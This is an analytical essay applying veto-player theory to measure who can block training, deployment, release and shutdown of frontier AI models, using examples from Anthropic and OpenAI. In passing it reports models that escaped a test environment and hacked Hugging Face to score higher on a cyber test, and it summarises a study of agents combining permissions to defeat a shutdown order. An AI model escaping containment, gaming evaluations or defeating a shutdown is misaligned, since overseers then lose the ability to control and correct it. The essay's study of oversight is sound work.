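# Counting veto players as a measure of checks on who directs frontier AI

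## What a veto player is and why to count them for frontier AI

Political scientists measure the checks on a government by counting its veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody reaches a new decision. A dictator who is the only veto player can change the law at will, but where there are three veto players, any one of them can stop a change that the other two want. For an AI developer, the count would cover the independent people or bodies that must agree before the company trains, alters or releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day). It would give an outsider some idea of how many people could stop a bad decision and how few could carry one through.

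Market share measures how much of the market a firm's decisions reach, not who makes them. Suppose five developers each hold a fifth of the market, and each answers to a single founder. Each founder can release a model without asking anyone, even though market share is evenly spread. A monopolist that needs the consent of its board, a safety committee and a regulator before every release may find it much harder to act than any of the five. Competition does not provide this check either, since a rival can sell a better or cheaper product but cannot block a release by withholding consent.

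### The definition

The modern concept comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose 1995 paper *Decision Making in Political Systems* defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor that must agree before policy can change. A collective veto player, such as a parliamentary chamber or a company board, decides by a vote of its members.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) developed the idea into a general theory and kept the earlier article's distinction between institutional and partisan veto players. Institutional veto players are those that a constitution names. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, whose membership can change without an election. A coalition party's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new law, because the government may find the votes elsewhere and parliament may defeat a bill that the whole coalition backs. Tsebelis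 still counts the party as a veto player because a partner that loses a serious disagreement can resign and force the formation of a new government.

His standard example of institutional players is the United States, where the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to a new law. As Tsebelis (2000) explains in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, two-thirds majorities in both chambers can overrule the president, so the president has a veto on only one of the two routes to changing the law.

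Tsebelis applies the definition strictly. Britain's upper chamber can delay most laws, but the lower chamber can overrule it, so he doesn't count it. He also leaves out the French president for ordinary legislation, because the president cannot block a law. The number can vary by issue. In Germany, the second chamber must consent to some laws but not others. Some people also block things without any formal right to. Tsebelis mentions the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who stopped a nomination by one president and a policy of the next. He sets such people aside when he compares many countries, assuming that the variations cancel out, but says that a case study must identify all of them. A count for a single AI company is a case study, so it must identify them too.

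### Three players on a line

A one-dimensional example is enough to show how the theory works. Each point on a horizontal line stands for a number of weeks of outside testing before a model's release. The company now requires two weeks, which is the status quo, and three players must agree to any change. The chief executive would most like four weeks, the board five and a safety committee nine. These are the players' ideal points, and each player prefers outcomes closer to its own.

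According to Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, each player will accept anything between the status quo and its mirror image on the far side of the player's ideal point. The chief executive's ideal point is two weeks above the status quo, so the chief executive will accept anything between two and six weeks. The board will accept anything between two and eight, and the committee anything between two and sixteen. All three ranges overlap between two and six weeks. Tsebelis calls this overlap the winset of the status quo, the set of outcomes that can replace it.

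If the status quo is instead seven weeks, the chief executive and the board want less testing and the committee wants more, so at least one of them would veto any change and the winset is empty. The same is true of any status quo between four weeks, the lowest ideal point, and nine weeks, the highest. This range is the unanimity core, which Koenig and Finke (2007) describe as the set of alternatives that nobody can change without leaving at least one member worse off. A policy inside the core stays in place until a player's preferences change or the set of players changes.

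What happens when a fourth player, say a large investor, gains a veto? Return to the status quo of two weeks.

- An investor who wants three weeks will accept only two to four. The winset shrinks from two-to-six to two-to-four.
- An investor who wants one week rejects every increase. Nothing can change.
- An investor who wants seven weeks accepts anything from two to twelve, and the winset stays as it was.

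Adding the investor cannot make the winset larger, wherever the investor sits on the line, because the new winset contains only those changes the first three players already accepted that the investor also accepts. Tsebelis made this his first proposition in 1995, and it holds for any number of dimensions. The investor who wants seven weeks is a case of absorption, in which a player drops out of the count because requiring its agreement adds no constraint.

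Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a stand-in for policy stability, meaning the impossibility of significant departures from the status quo. He takes no view on whether stability is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. A veto over changes to an AI testing rule, for example, protects a lax rule as well as a strict one.

The outcome within the winset depends heavily on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls the player that can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer the agenda setter. If the chief executive is the agenda setter, it will propose four weeks, and the board and the committee will accept because they prefer four to two. The board would propose five, and the committee would propose just under six, the most that the chief executive will accept. The outcome therefore varies by almost two weeks even though the same three players hold vetoes, and when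 the chief executive proposes, it gets exactly what it wants despite the other two vetoes. Tsebelis traces the point back to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote of tribunes with "only the right of protesting by their veto" while their opponents held executive power. The agenda setter's advantage shrinks with the winset and disappears inside the core, where no offer can succeed.

An override has the opposite effect from an added veto. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a later work on constitutional amendment, states that adding a required consent never makes change easier and that adding an alternative procedure never makes it harder. Tsebelis gives a French example in the 2000 paper. When President Mitterrand refused to sign a conservative government's ordinances, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which the president could not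 veto. Likewise, if a company gives management two ways to approve a release, the check is only as strong as the easier one.

### Distance and division

In Tsebelis's theory, policy stability depends on three things, including the number of veto players and their congruence, meaning how close their positions are. Suppose the chief executive, the board and the committee all came to want five weeks. The core would shrink to a single point, the winset would stretch from two to eight weeks, and the three veto players would constrain policy no more than one would. If their positions moved apart again, the core would grow. Tsebelis suggests that the US president and both chambers of Congress may likewise count as one player during the first hundred days of the New Deal.

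Cohesion is the similarity of positions inside a collective veto player. On a single line, a board that votes by simple majority behaves like its median member, the one with as many colleagues on one side as on the other. When the board has to settle two matters together, such as weeks of testing and spending on security, there is usually no such member, and different majorities can form behind different packages. Let d be the distance from the board's centre to the status quo, and let r be the radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of members on or to each side of it. According to Tsebelis, any change that some majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the centre. For a single person, r is zero. A less cohesive board has a larger r, so a majority can prefer more changes, and policy stability falls.

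Under a supermajority rule the effect reverses, as Tsebelis showed in 2000: a board that needs a two-thirds vote can approve fewer changes the more its members' views differ. The amendment study gives a simple example that applies to boards as well as parliaments. Seven members hold positions at points one to seven on a line. If a change needs five votes, no policy between points three and five can be changed. If it needs six, the same is true of any policy between points two and six. Anyone who counts a board as one veto player therefore also needs to know its voting rule.

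### What carries over to a company

The geometry applies unchanged to companies, because a bylaw that requires a board's consent has the same effect on the diagram as a constitution that requires a senate's. Institutional and partisan veto players also have rough counterparts in a company. A charter names the board much as a constitution names a chamber, and a bloc of directors loyal to one investor resembles a party in a coalition.

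Anyone can read a constitution, but the documents that determine who may approve a training run or a release are often secret, so an outsider can miss a body that has power or count one that has none. Even a published rule may not be followed. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) built an index of how hard constitutions are to amend, but included only ninety-four democracies, because elsewhere the written constitution could be irrelevant to what happens. A safety policy can be irrelevant in the same way if management can waive it when it becomes inconvenient.

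Positions are also harder to find, because directors mostly don't publish programmes or vote in the open as parties do. Political scientists already have this difficulty with countries. Ganghof's (2003) review of the field, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, found three recurring problems: telling real veto players from merely influential people, establishing what they want, and deciding whether unlike players deserve equal weight. Scholars usually infer preferences from the very behaviour they are trying to explain, and Ganghof warns that a flexible enough analyst can nearly always produce a veto-player story. One of his examples is a study of pension reform in Britain, where a supposedly unchecked government made concessions. The study then split the executive into several players so that the theory still worked. An analyst could just as easily explain a delayed AI release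 by deciding afterwards that a safety team had a veto.

The largest difference between a company and a government is that a chief executive can often dismiss the people who object, whereas a US president cannot fire a senator. Politicians do sometimes remove a veto player, but it can be hard. Tsebelis notes that the French Socialists had to shed their Communist partners before they could enact an austerity programme, which meant breaking up a governing coalition. Removing a head of safety may take only one meeting. Ganghof points out that the theory also assumes no side payments, and that without this assumption even many veto players could easily strike a deal. In a company, salaries, shares and promotions are side payments, and the person who wants the decision may control them. Dismissal and pay both weaken vetoes that look sound in the documents, so a count based on documents alone will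 tend to be too high.

### Vetoes in writing on AI governance

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics statements and impact assessments identify the risks of military uses of AI research but give no one the authority to act on them. They propose legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of research, while leaving inquiry and publication free. Specified triggers, including credible military integration and surveillance of marginalised groups, would activate the veto. A committee would decide, and representatives of the affected communities would have the same power on it as technical experts. There would also be an appeals procedure and protection against retaliation. Universities could write such vetoes into contracts, and funders could make grants conditional on them.

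The argument about retaliation closely fits the problem of dismissal in companies. The formal model behind the proposal supports it less strongly. It gives the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of n actors as αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the rest. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13 per cent. The model sets the share at 100 per cent when there is a binding veto, so it illustrates the claim but cannot test it. The paper has no data on actual vetoes and lists studying them as future work.

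Sahoo and colleagues also use the word "veto" more loosely than Tsebelis does. Their "veto points" include any moment at which an institution could have refused, such as the acceptance of a military grant, even where nobody has a protected right to refuse. They also liken the International Atomic Energy Agency's right to inspect nuclear facilities to a veto. Under Tsebelis's definition, a right to inspect does not by itself make the agency a veto player, because the activity can go ahead without its agreement. His stricter definition also explains why adding veto players strengthens control in his model, while adding actors to the chain weakens it in theirs, since those actors share responsibility but cannot block a decision.

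Their paper does not count the veto players at any AI developer, and there appears to be no published index that does. Many such indices exist for countries. Ganghof found that they include anywhere from two to ten kinds of veto player and rank the same countries quite differently. A count for AI companies has to adapt rules that political scientists wrote for governments. Those rules don't cover some cases, such as a safety chief whom the chief executive can fire, so whoever does the counting must choose how to score each one and state the choice openly.

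## Choosing which decision to count

A developer has no single number of veto players, because someone who can block one decision may have no say over another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had separate restrictions on three decisions. It had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models until January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. And for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research aimed at improving future ones. Anthropic could therefore be using a finished model internally while withholding it from the public, and an outsider who knew who must agree to the public use would still not know who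 must agree to the internal use.

None of these restrictions is by itself evidence of a veto. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement of the training delay, which begins "We recently decided". That wording doesn't show whether the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needed anyone's agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced his company to pause its own training. If Altman could have continued anyway, nobody vetoed the training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A count should record who could have stopped a training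 run if the chief executive had wanted it to go ahead.

### Six decisions

In the standard model of a vote, voters choose between a single proposal and the status quo (*Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*, 2013). Each decision therefore needs its own count, and whoever counts has to determine what happens if the parties don't agree. Six decisions cover most of what a developer does with a frontier model.

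| Decision | What continues without agreement | Who usually proposes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The company works with the models it has | Research leaders or the chief executive |
| Altering a model | The model keeps its weights, instructions and behaviour rules | Research or product teams |
| Internal deployment | Staff go on using the previous model | Research and engineering teams |
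| Public release | The public goes on using the previous model | Product leaders or the chief executive |
| Giving one customer special access | The customer gets the same model and safeguards as everyone else | Sales staff or the customer |
| Halting a model in use | The model keeps running | Safety or security staff, or a government |

The last column is an assumption about how such companies work. Anyone counting veto players should check it for each developer, which can be hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published safety policies, gave one company 25 per cent for its account of its governance structure. The policy set out stages of planning, evaluating and deciding, but didn't give enough detail on which bodies took part. It matters who the proposer is because a proposer's own veto doesn't check the proposal. A chief executive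 who proposes a release and must also consent to it adds nothing to the count for that release.

Work usually continues under the status quo. While Anthropic waits 14 days to use a new model in research, its researchers keep using the old one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to a forecasting model of AI progress. In that forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Gould and Bostock attribute the modest effect to the small gap between the new AI model and the best one already in use. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but the reasoning applies to any veto over internal deployment, because the veto can withhold only the new model's advantage over the one staff already have.

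Alteration is the hardest decision to define. A release has a date, but a company can retrain and reconnect its internal systems continuously, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Whoever counts therefore has to choose a threshold. A sensible threshold would cover any retraining of the weights and any edit to the standing instructions that a chatbot, such as Elon Musk's Grok, follows in every conversation. It also matters who decides whether a change is large enough to need approval. Under the European Union's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, a material change in capabilities triggers a new assessment, but the developer judges what is material. A company employee with the same discretion could bypass every veto player by calling a change minor.

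Special access needs its own count because it can bypass a restriction on general release. People who have no say over what the public gets might approve giving a favoured customer a model early or with fewer safeguards.

### What a release gate misses

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined internal deployment, which it defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It concluded that governance of the practice "appears absent" for highly advanced systems, and noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A body that could veto only public release could not have prevented any internal use during those months. Safe Superintelligence planned to make a safe superintelligence its only product, so a release veto might not apply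 until the company had already built and used its most dangerous systems.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that staff may be able to change an internal model's instructions and behaviour rules, and that the model may have permission to launch training runs. Approving an internal deployment can therefore also hand over control of how models are altered and trained, even if those decisions have their own vetoes.

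Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence and that much of their account was about what companies could do. Mills (2026) has since reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios describes the hack as an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Mills also reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If companies stopped releasing their best models, vetoes over release would no longer restrain anyone's use of them.

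The law had not closed this gap when Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks in January 2026. California and New York explicitly covered internal use, but mainly by requiring companies to report on it, which gives nobody the power to refuse. A proposed federal law allowed enforcement only after external release. Stix and colleagues had recommended that companies set up a board to oversee internal deployment, which would be a veto player only if deployment required its consent. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include a risk assessment whenever a company starts training or internally deploying a new frontier model, which would add no veto. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), they also include a power that would add one, to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without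 matching improvements in safety.

### Published weights

A company that offers a model as an online service keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can still alter the model or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The company's board can forbid changes to the company's own copy, but it can't stop other people from changing theirs. A licence may prohibit some alterations and let the company sue over them afterwards, but it doesn't let the company block them in advance.

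Once a model's weights are published, no one can veto later changes to the model. The smallest sufficient group for altering it falls to one person, who could be anywhere, and the company can no longer halt every copy. A count of vetoes over public release should therefore separate publishing weights from launching an online service, because a veto over publication is the last one the company's own bodies will have.

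### Starting and stopping

Vetoes can slow the release of a dangerous model, but they can also prevent its shutdown. Suppose the chief executive, the board and a safety committee must all agree to any change in a model's availability. Before release, the committee can keep a dangerous model off the market by refusing to agree. After release, the running model is the status quo, so the same rule lets the chief executive keep it running even if the board and the committee both want it shut down.

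A company with many veto players could be slow to withdraw a faulty model, which is a serious objection to treating a high count as good. The usual reply is that stopping a model should require fewer agreements than releasing it. A company with three veto players, for example, could require all three to agree to a release but let any one of them halt the model. It could also let each approval expire after 90 days unless all three renew it, so that any of them could end the deployment by not renewing.

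*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a default of this sort for frontier developers. Whenever a model failed a set of safety evaluations, its developer would pause certain research and development, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The pause would then be the status quo, and vetoes over resuming would protect it.

Someone who can halt a model alone can do so by mistake or threaten to do so to win an unrelated argument, and a halt could disrupt customers who may depend on the service. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a study of how automated systems could defeat a shutdown order, recommends that vetoes be narrow and time-bound, and lists paralysis as the main drawback of spreading them among institutions. One compromise would let any of the three players halt the model for a week and require a board majority to extend the halt. The reply is harder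 to apply to altering a model, because the same power to block changes can preserve a safeguard or delay the repair of a security flaw.

Promises to stop need the same scrutiny as promises to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The count depends on whether he could stop alone, whether the board could stop without him, or whether both would have to agree. Anthropic's own rules may not decide the matter, because a halt may also come from outside the company. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026.

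### Winning groups

The theory of voting games makes these counts exact. It describes a rule by its players and a list of winning groups, those "capable of approving a proposal" (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025, *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*). Adding a member never turns a winning group into a losing one, so the list needs only the minimal winning groups, which would lose if any member left. *The topology of simple games* (2025) notes that the other winning groups follow from these. A veto player belongs to every winning group, and the smallest sufficient group is the smallest on the list.

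With four players and two minimal winning groups, {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, player 2 is the only veto player because no one else is in both groups. The smallest sufficient group has two members, since players 1 and 2 can act without the others.

Suppose a seven-member board decides by majority, the chief executive is a member, and the company's rules also require the chief executive's separate consent. If the players are the board and the chief executive, there are two veto players, because a decision needs both. If the players are individual people, the chief executive needs three of the other six directors to make a majority of four. There are twenty ways to choose those three. The chief executive is in all twenty of the resulting groups and each other director is in only ten, so only the chief executive has a personal veto. If the chief executive were not a board member, the smallest sufficient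 group would be five people, because the board would still need four votes, but the board and the chief executive would still be two veto players.

Suppose three of the directors represent one investor and always vote together. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues treat such a bloc as a single player in a smaller game. The chief executive still needs three other votes but has to persuade only one party to get them. An analyst who reports the smallest sufficient group as four people should also report that two independent parties are enough.

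### Approval and objection

A body that must approve a decision can block it by doing nothing, while a body that may only object has to act. Suppose the seven-member board needs four votes either to approve a release or to object to one, and three directors favour the release, three oppose it and one is absent. Neither side has four votes, so the release fails if it needs approval but goes ahead if the board may only object.

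When all seven directors vote yes or no, the two rules give the same result, because any proposal with fewer than four supporters has at least four opponents. The results can differ when directors are absent, undecided or unaware of the proposal. Management gains nothing by hiding the plan from a board that must approve it, but may gain a lot if the board can only object before a deadline. One reasonable choice is to score a binding right to object as a conditional veto, because it works only if the body learns of the plan and acts in time. A right to object that management can override is a nominal veto.

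### Blocking without a veto

Some decisions can be blocked even though they have no veto player. Suppose the chief executive and the head of research can together approve an internal deployment, and an emergency procedure lets the heads of security and product approve it instead. Nobody belongs to both winning groups, so there are no veto players, but the deployment is blocked if one person in each pair refuses. Those two people form a hitting set, a set with at least one member in every winning group. The size of the smallest hitting set is the fewest refusals that can block a decision. In the seven-member board example it is one, because the chief executive can block a decision alone. Without the chief executive, blocking takes four of the other six directors.

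Sahoo and Shenk apply this idea to shutdowns. In their model, five software agents run parts of a computing system, and a government has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI workload to stop. They work out by hand which groups of agents have enough permissions between them to restart it. No agent can do so alone from the ordinary starting point, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can. Only one agent has the power to restart workloads, so it belongs to every successful group, as a veto player would. The smallest hitting set therefore has one member, and removing that agent's power to restart workloads blocks every route.

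The analysis also shows that powers approved separately can combine to defeat a stop. The agents' emergency powers come in four parts, each approved by a different office. No single part is enough to defeat the stop, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. A developer could make the same mistake by approving a model's internal deployment in one meeting and its access to the training system in another. The model could then start a training run that none of the usual veto players had agreed to. Earlier actions also matter, because from some starting points in Sahoo and Shenk's model the restarting agent can defeat the stop alone, so a count can fall even though the written rules stay the same.

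Sahoo and Shenk ran no code or experiments, and their agents follow fixed permissions, so the result concerns what can happen under an arrangement, not how often it does. Its most useful finding for a count is that better monitoring and a secure way to reissue the order allowed the authorities to stop the workload again, but it stayed off only if they also restricted the power to restart it. If a single engineer can switch a model back on, a unanimous board can stop it only until that engineer acts, so a count for halting a model should come with one for restarting it.

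## Testing whether a board, safety team or workforce can really say no

The arithmetic of winning groups assumes that a decision fails when a body withholds its agreement. This is often doubtful in an AI company, where, for instance, a safety committee may only be able to advise, or the chief executive may be free to replace its members. The seven questions below adapt Tsebelis's definition of a veto player to such a company. They are one possible list, not an established scale.

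### Seven questions

1. Is the power binding or advisory? The verbs in a charter, bylaw or safety policy usually settle this. A body that must approve a release can block it, while a body that reviews, advises or receives reports cannot.

2. Must the company ask the body? A written procedure should send it every decision of the kind in question. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who has the final say at Anthropic over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, replied that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

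3. Does the body learn enough, early enough? The useful evidence is the date on which it received the test results, the date of the decision, and the name of whoever wrote the report. A board that gets all its information from the chief executive can block only what the chief executive mentions.

4. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members? Appointment clauses and employment contracts answer this, and so do departures. When OpenAI introduced its safety framework in 2023, the chief executive appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group for terms of one year, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. A member who objected too often might not get a second term.

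5. Who can override or abolish it? Amendment clauses help here, as do older versions of the same document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of Google DeepMind's safety policy. The earlier version named three councils that took part in governance. The later one had only an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider could no longer tell which body to count.

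6. Who can enforce its decision? The answer may be a court, a regulator or whoever controls the computers. Under a Californian law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. It also matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one the company publishes to comply with that law, and it overlaps with OpenAI's better-known Preparedness Framework only in some areas.

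7. Has it ever blocked anything? The best evidence is a proposal that management wanted and had to drop.

### Sorting the answers

A check is a real veto if its power is binding and enforceable, the company must consult it in time to stop the decision, and the person who wants the decision can't dismiss, override or abolish it. A check that fails any of these conditions is only a nominal veto. The rule is strict because a single weakness can be enough to let a decision through. If a check meets all the conditions only in stated circumstances, such as when a model crosses a risk threshold, it is a conditional veto.

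Somebody can nearly always overrule or replace a body that says no. Shareholders can often replace a board, and a legislature can abolish a regulator. Excluding every such body could leave no vetoes to count, so the rule depends on who has that power. If the chief executive can overrule a safety committee, the committee's veto over the chief executive's proposals is nominal. If only the board can overrule the committee, the chief executive still has to persuade one of them. The committee's veto is then conditional, because the board can override it, and a proposal is certain to be blocked only if both refuse.

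A body's record of approvals and refusals helps answer the other questions but is not a further requirement. Management may never propose what it expects a committee to reject, so a real veto may never show up in the record, and a long run of approvals could come from a powerful committee or a powerless one. A refusal that management accepted against its own wishes is much more informative. Ganghof's warning about explanations made up after the event also applies here, so an analyst should answer the other questions before looking at the record. Where the documents are secret, the answer is "unknown" and the count becomes a range, so a company with one real veto and one unknown has one or two veto players.

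### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had the legal power to do so. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", according to OpenAI's published summary.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) names the six directors. Two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who was not at the meeting. If Altman's dismissal needed a majority of all six, the other four must all have voted for it, so any one of them could have blocked it.

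The decision lasted less than a week. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as the company's president the same day. By 18 November there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). On 20 November it announced that it would hire the two men to lead a new research lab. That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had opposed Altman and Brockman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

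WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances, though people have often taken it for a dispute about safety. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal and that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but a committee of the new board had hired it. Its finding on safety is the best evidence available, though it is hard to check because OpenAI published only a summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who said the dismissal happened because Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercialisation, had split with directors who favoured the company's nonprofit mission.

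The board was trying to change the status quo, which was Altman in office, so it wasn't using a veto in Tsebelis's terms. The employees came closer to acting as the veto player because, with Microsoft's help, they prevented the change from lasting.

The board's power to dismiss Altman was nominal because it did not survive retaliation, though an analyst who had read only the bylaws on 16 November would probably have called it real. The power was binding, the board could use it without being invited to, and no court or regulator overruled the board. By the directors' own account, information was a problem, because Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and this had hindered their work. Altman could not dismiss the directors by himself, but his supporters could make the company unworkable until the directors left. The board had the right to remove the chief executive but couldn't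 keep a functioning company without him.

The implications for a veto over a model are less clear. The board did not try to block a release that week, and employees who would resign over a popular chief executive might accept a delayed product. But dismissal is a board's last resort against a chief executive who ignores its other decisions. If a board can't carry out a dismissal, its refusal to approve a release is also weaker, though nobody knows by how much.

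The episode is evidence that the staff had power, but not that they favored caution. Those who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast without considering safety. Their threat protected the chief executive from the board, the only body with the legal right to remove him. A workforce can block attempts to restrain a reckless decision as well as the decision itself.

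### Who recommends and who decides

A safety team's powers usually come from a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if they become dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting deployment plans and eight include conditions for halting development. But management usually judges whether a model meets those conditions.

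OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, consists of company leaders from several departments and recommends the safeguards that a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". The recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for further tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Stelling and colleagues also point to a provision that lets the leadership decide without the group. The group therefore has only an advisory role. Its veto is nominal, and it doesn't belong in the formal count either, because no decision requires its agreement. A committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the leadership, but that is a separate check.

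Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversaw the policy. If both had to agree, the officer had a binding veto on paper. Its force in practice would depend largely on whether the chief executive could dismiss the officer.

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, a smaller developer. The table lists the five companies they treat as the frontier, with each one's score for risk governance, the part of the assessment that covers who decides and who checks.

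| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

Converting these scores into vetoes would be a mistake. OpenAI received 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, which cannot block anything. Six companies received 75 per cent for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but a clear procedure can still leave the decision to one person.

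The criteria closest to an independent veto had some of the lowest scores. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25 per cent for a board-level risk committee. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A board that relies on those evaluators may therefore see only the findings that management allows them to report.

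Even the promises to stop are weaker than METR's tally might suggest. No company scored more than 50 per cent for its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI's commitment was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Some policies also let a company lower its standards when competitors lower theirs. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if a rival had developed similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, which would have weakened a condition that its own safety staff were relying on.

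SaferAI graded companies on what they had written rather than what they did, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or badly despite strong private procedures. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Anthropic's scores are already out of date, because in February 2026 it issued a new policy that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, but because it could remove the commitment itself, the commitment did not give anyone else a veto.

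### A framework that slowed a model

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's highest risk level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed any model at that level.

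The rule evidently affected what OpenAI did with a valuable product. But Altman and his colleagues had the final say, so the slowdown, like Anthropic's training delay, is not evidence of a veto.

They could also change the rule. On 18 August, between the two announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The new version may well be stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, described plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning. But people who can tighten a rule on their own can generally loosen it too, so the framework is better understood as a policy of the leadership than as a check on it.

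### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, and under the 2023 framework the Safety Advisory Group reviewed its work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

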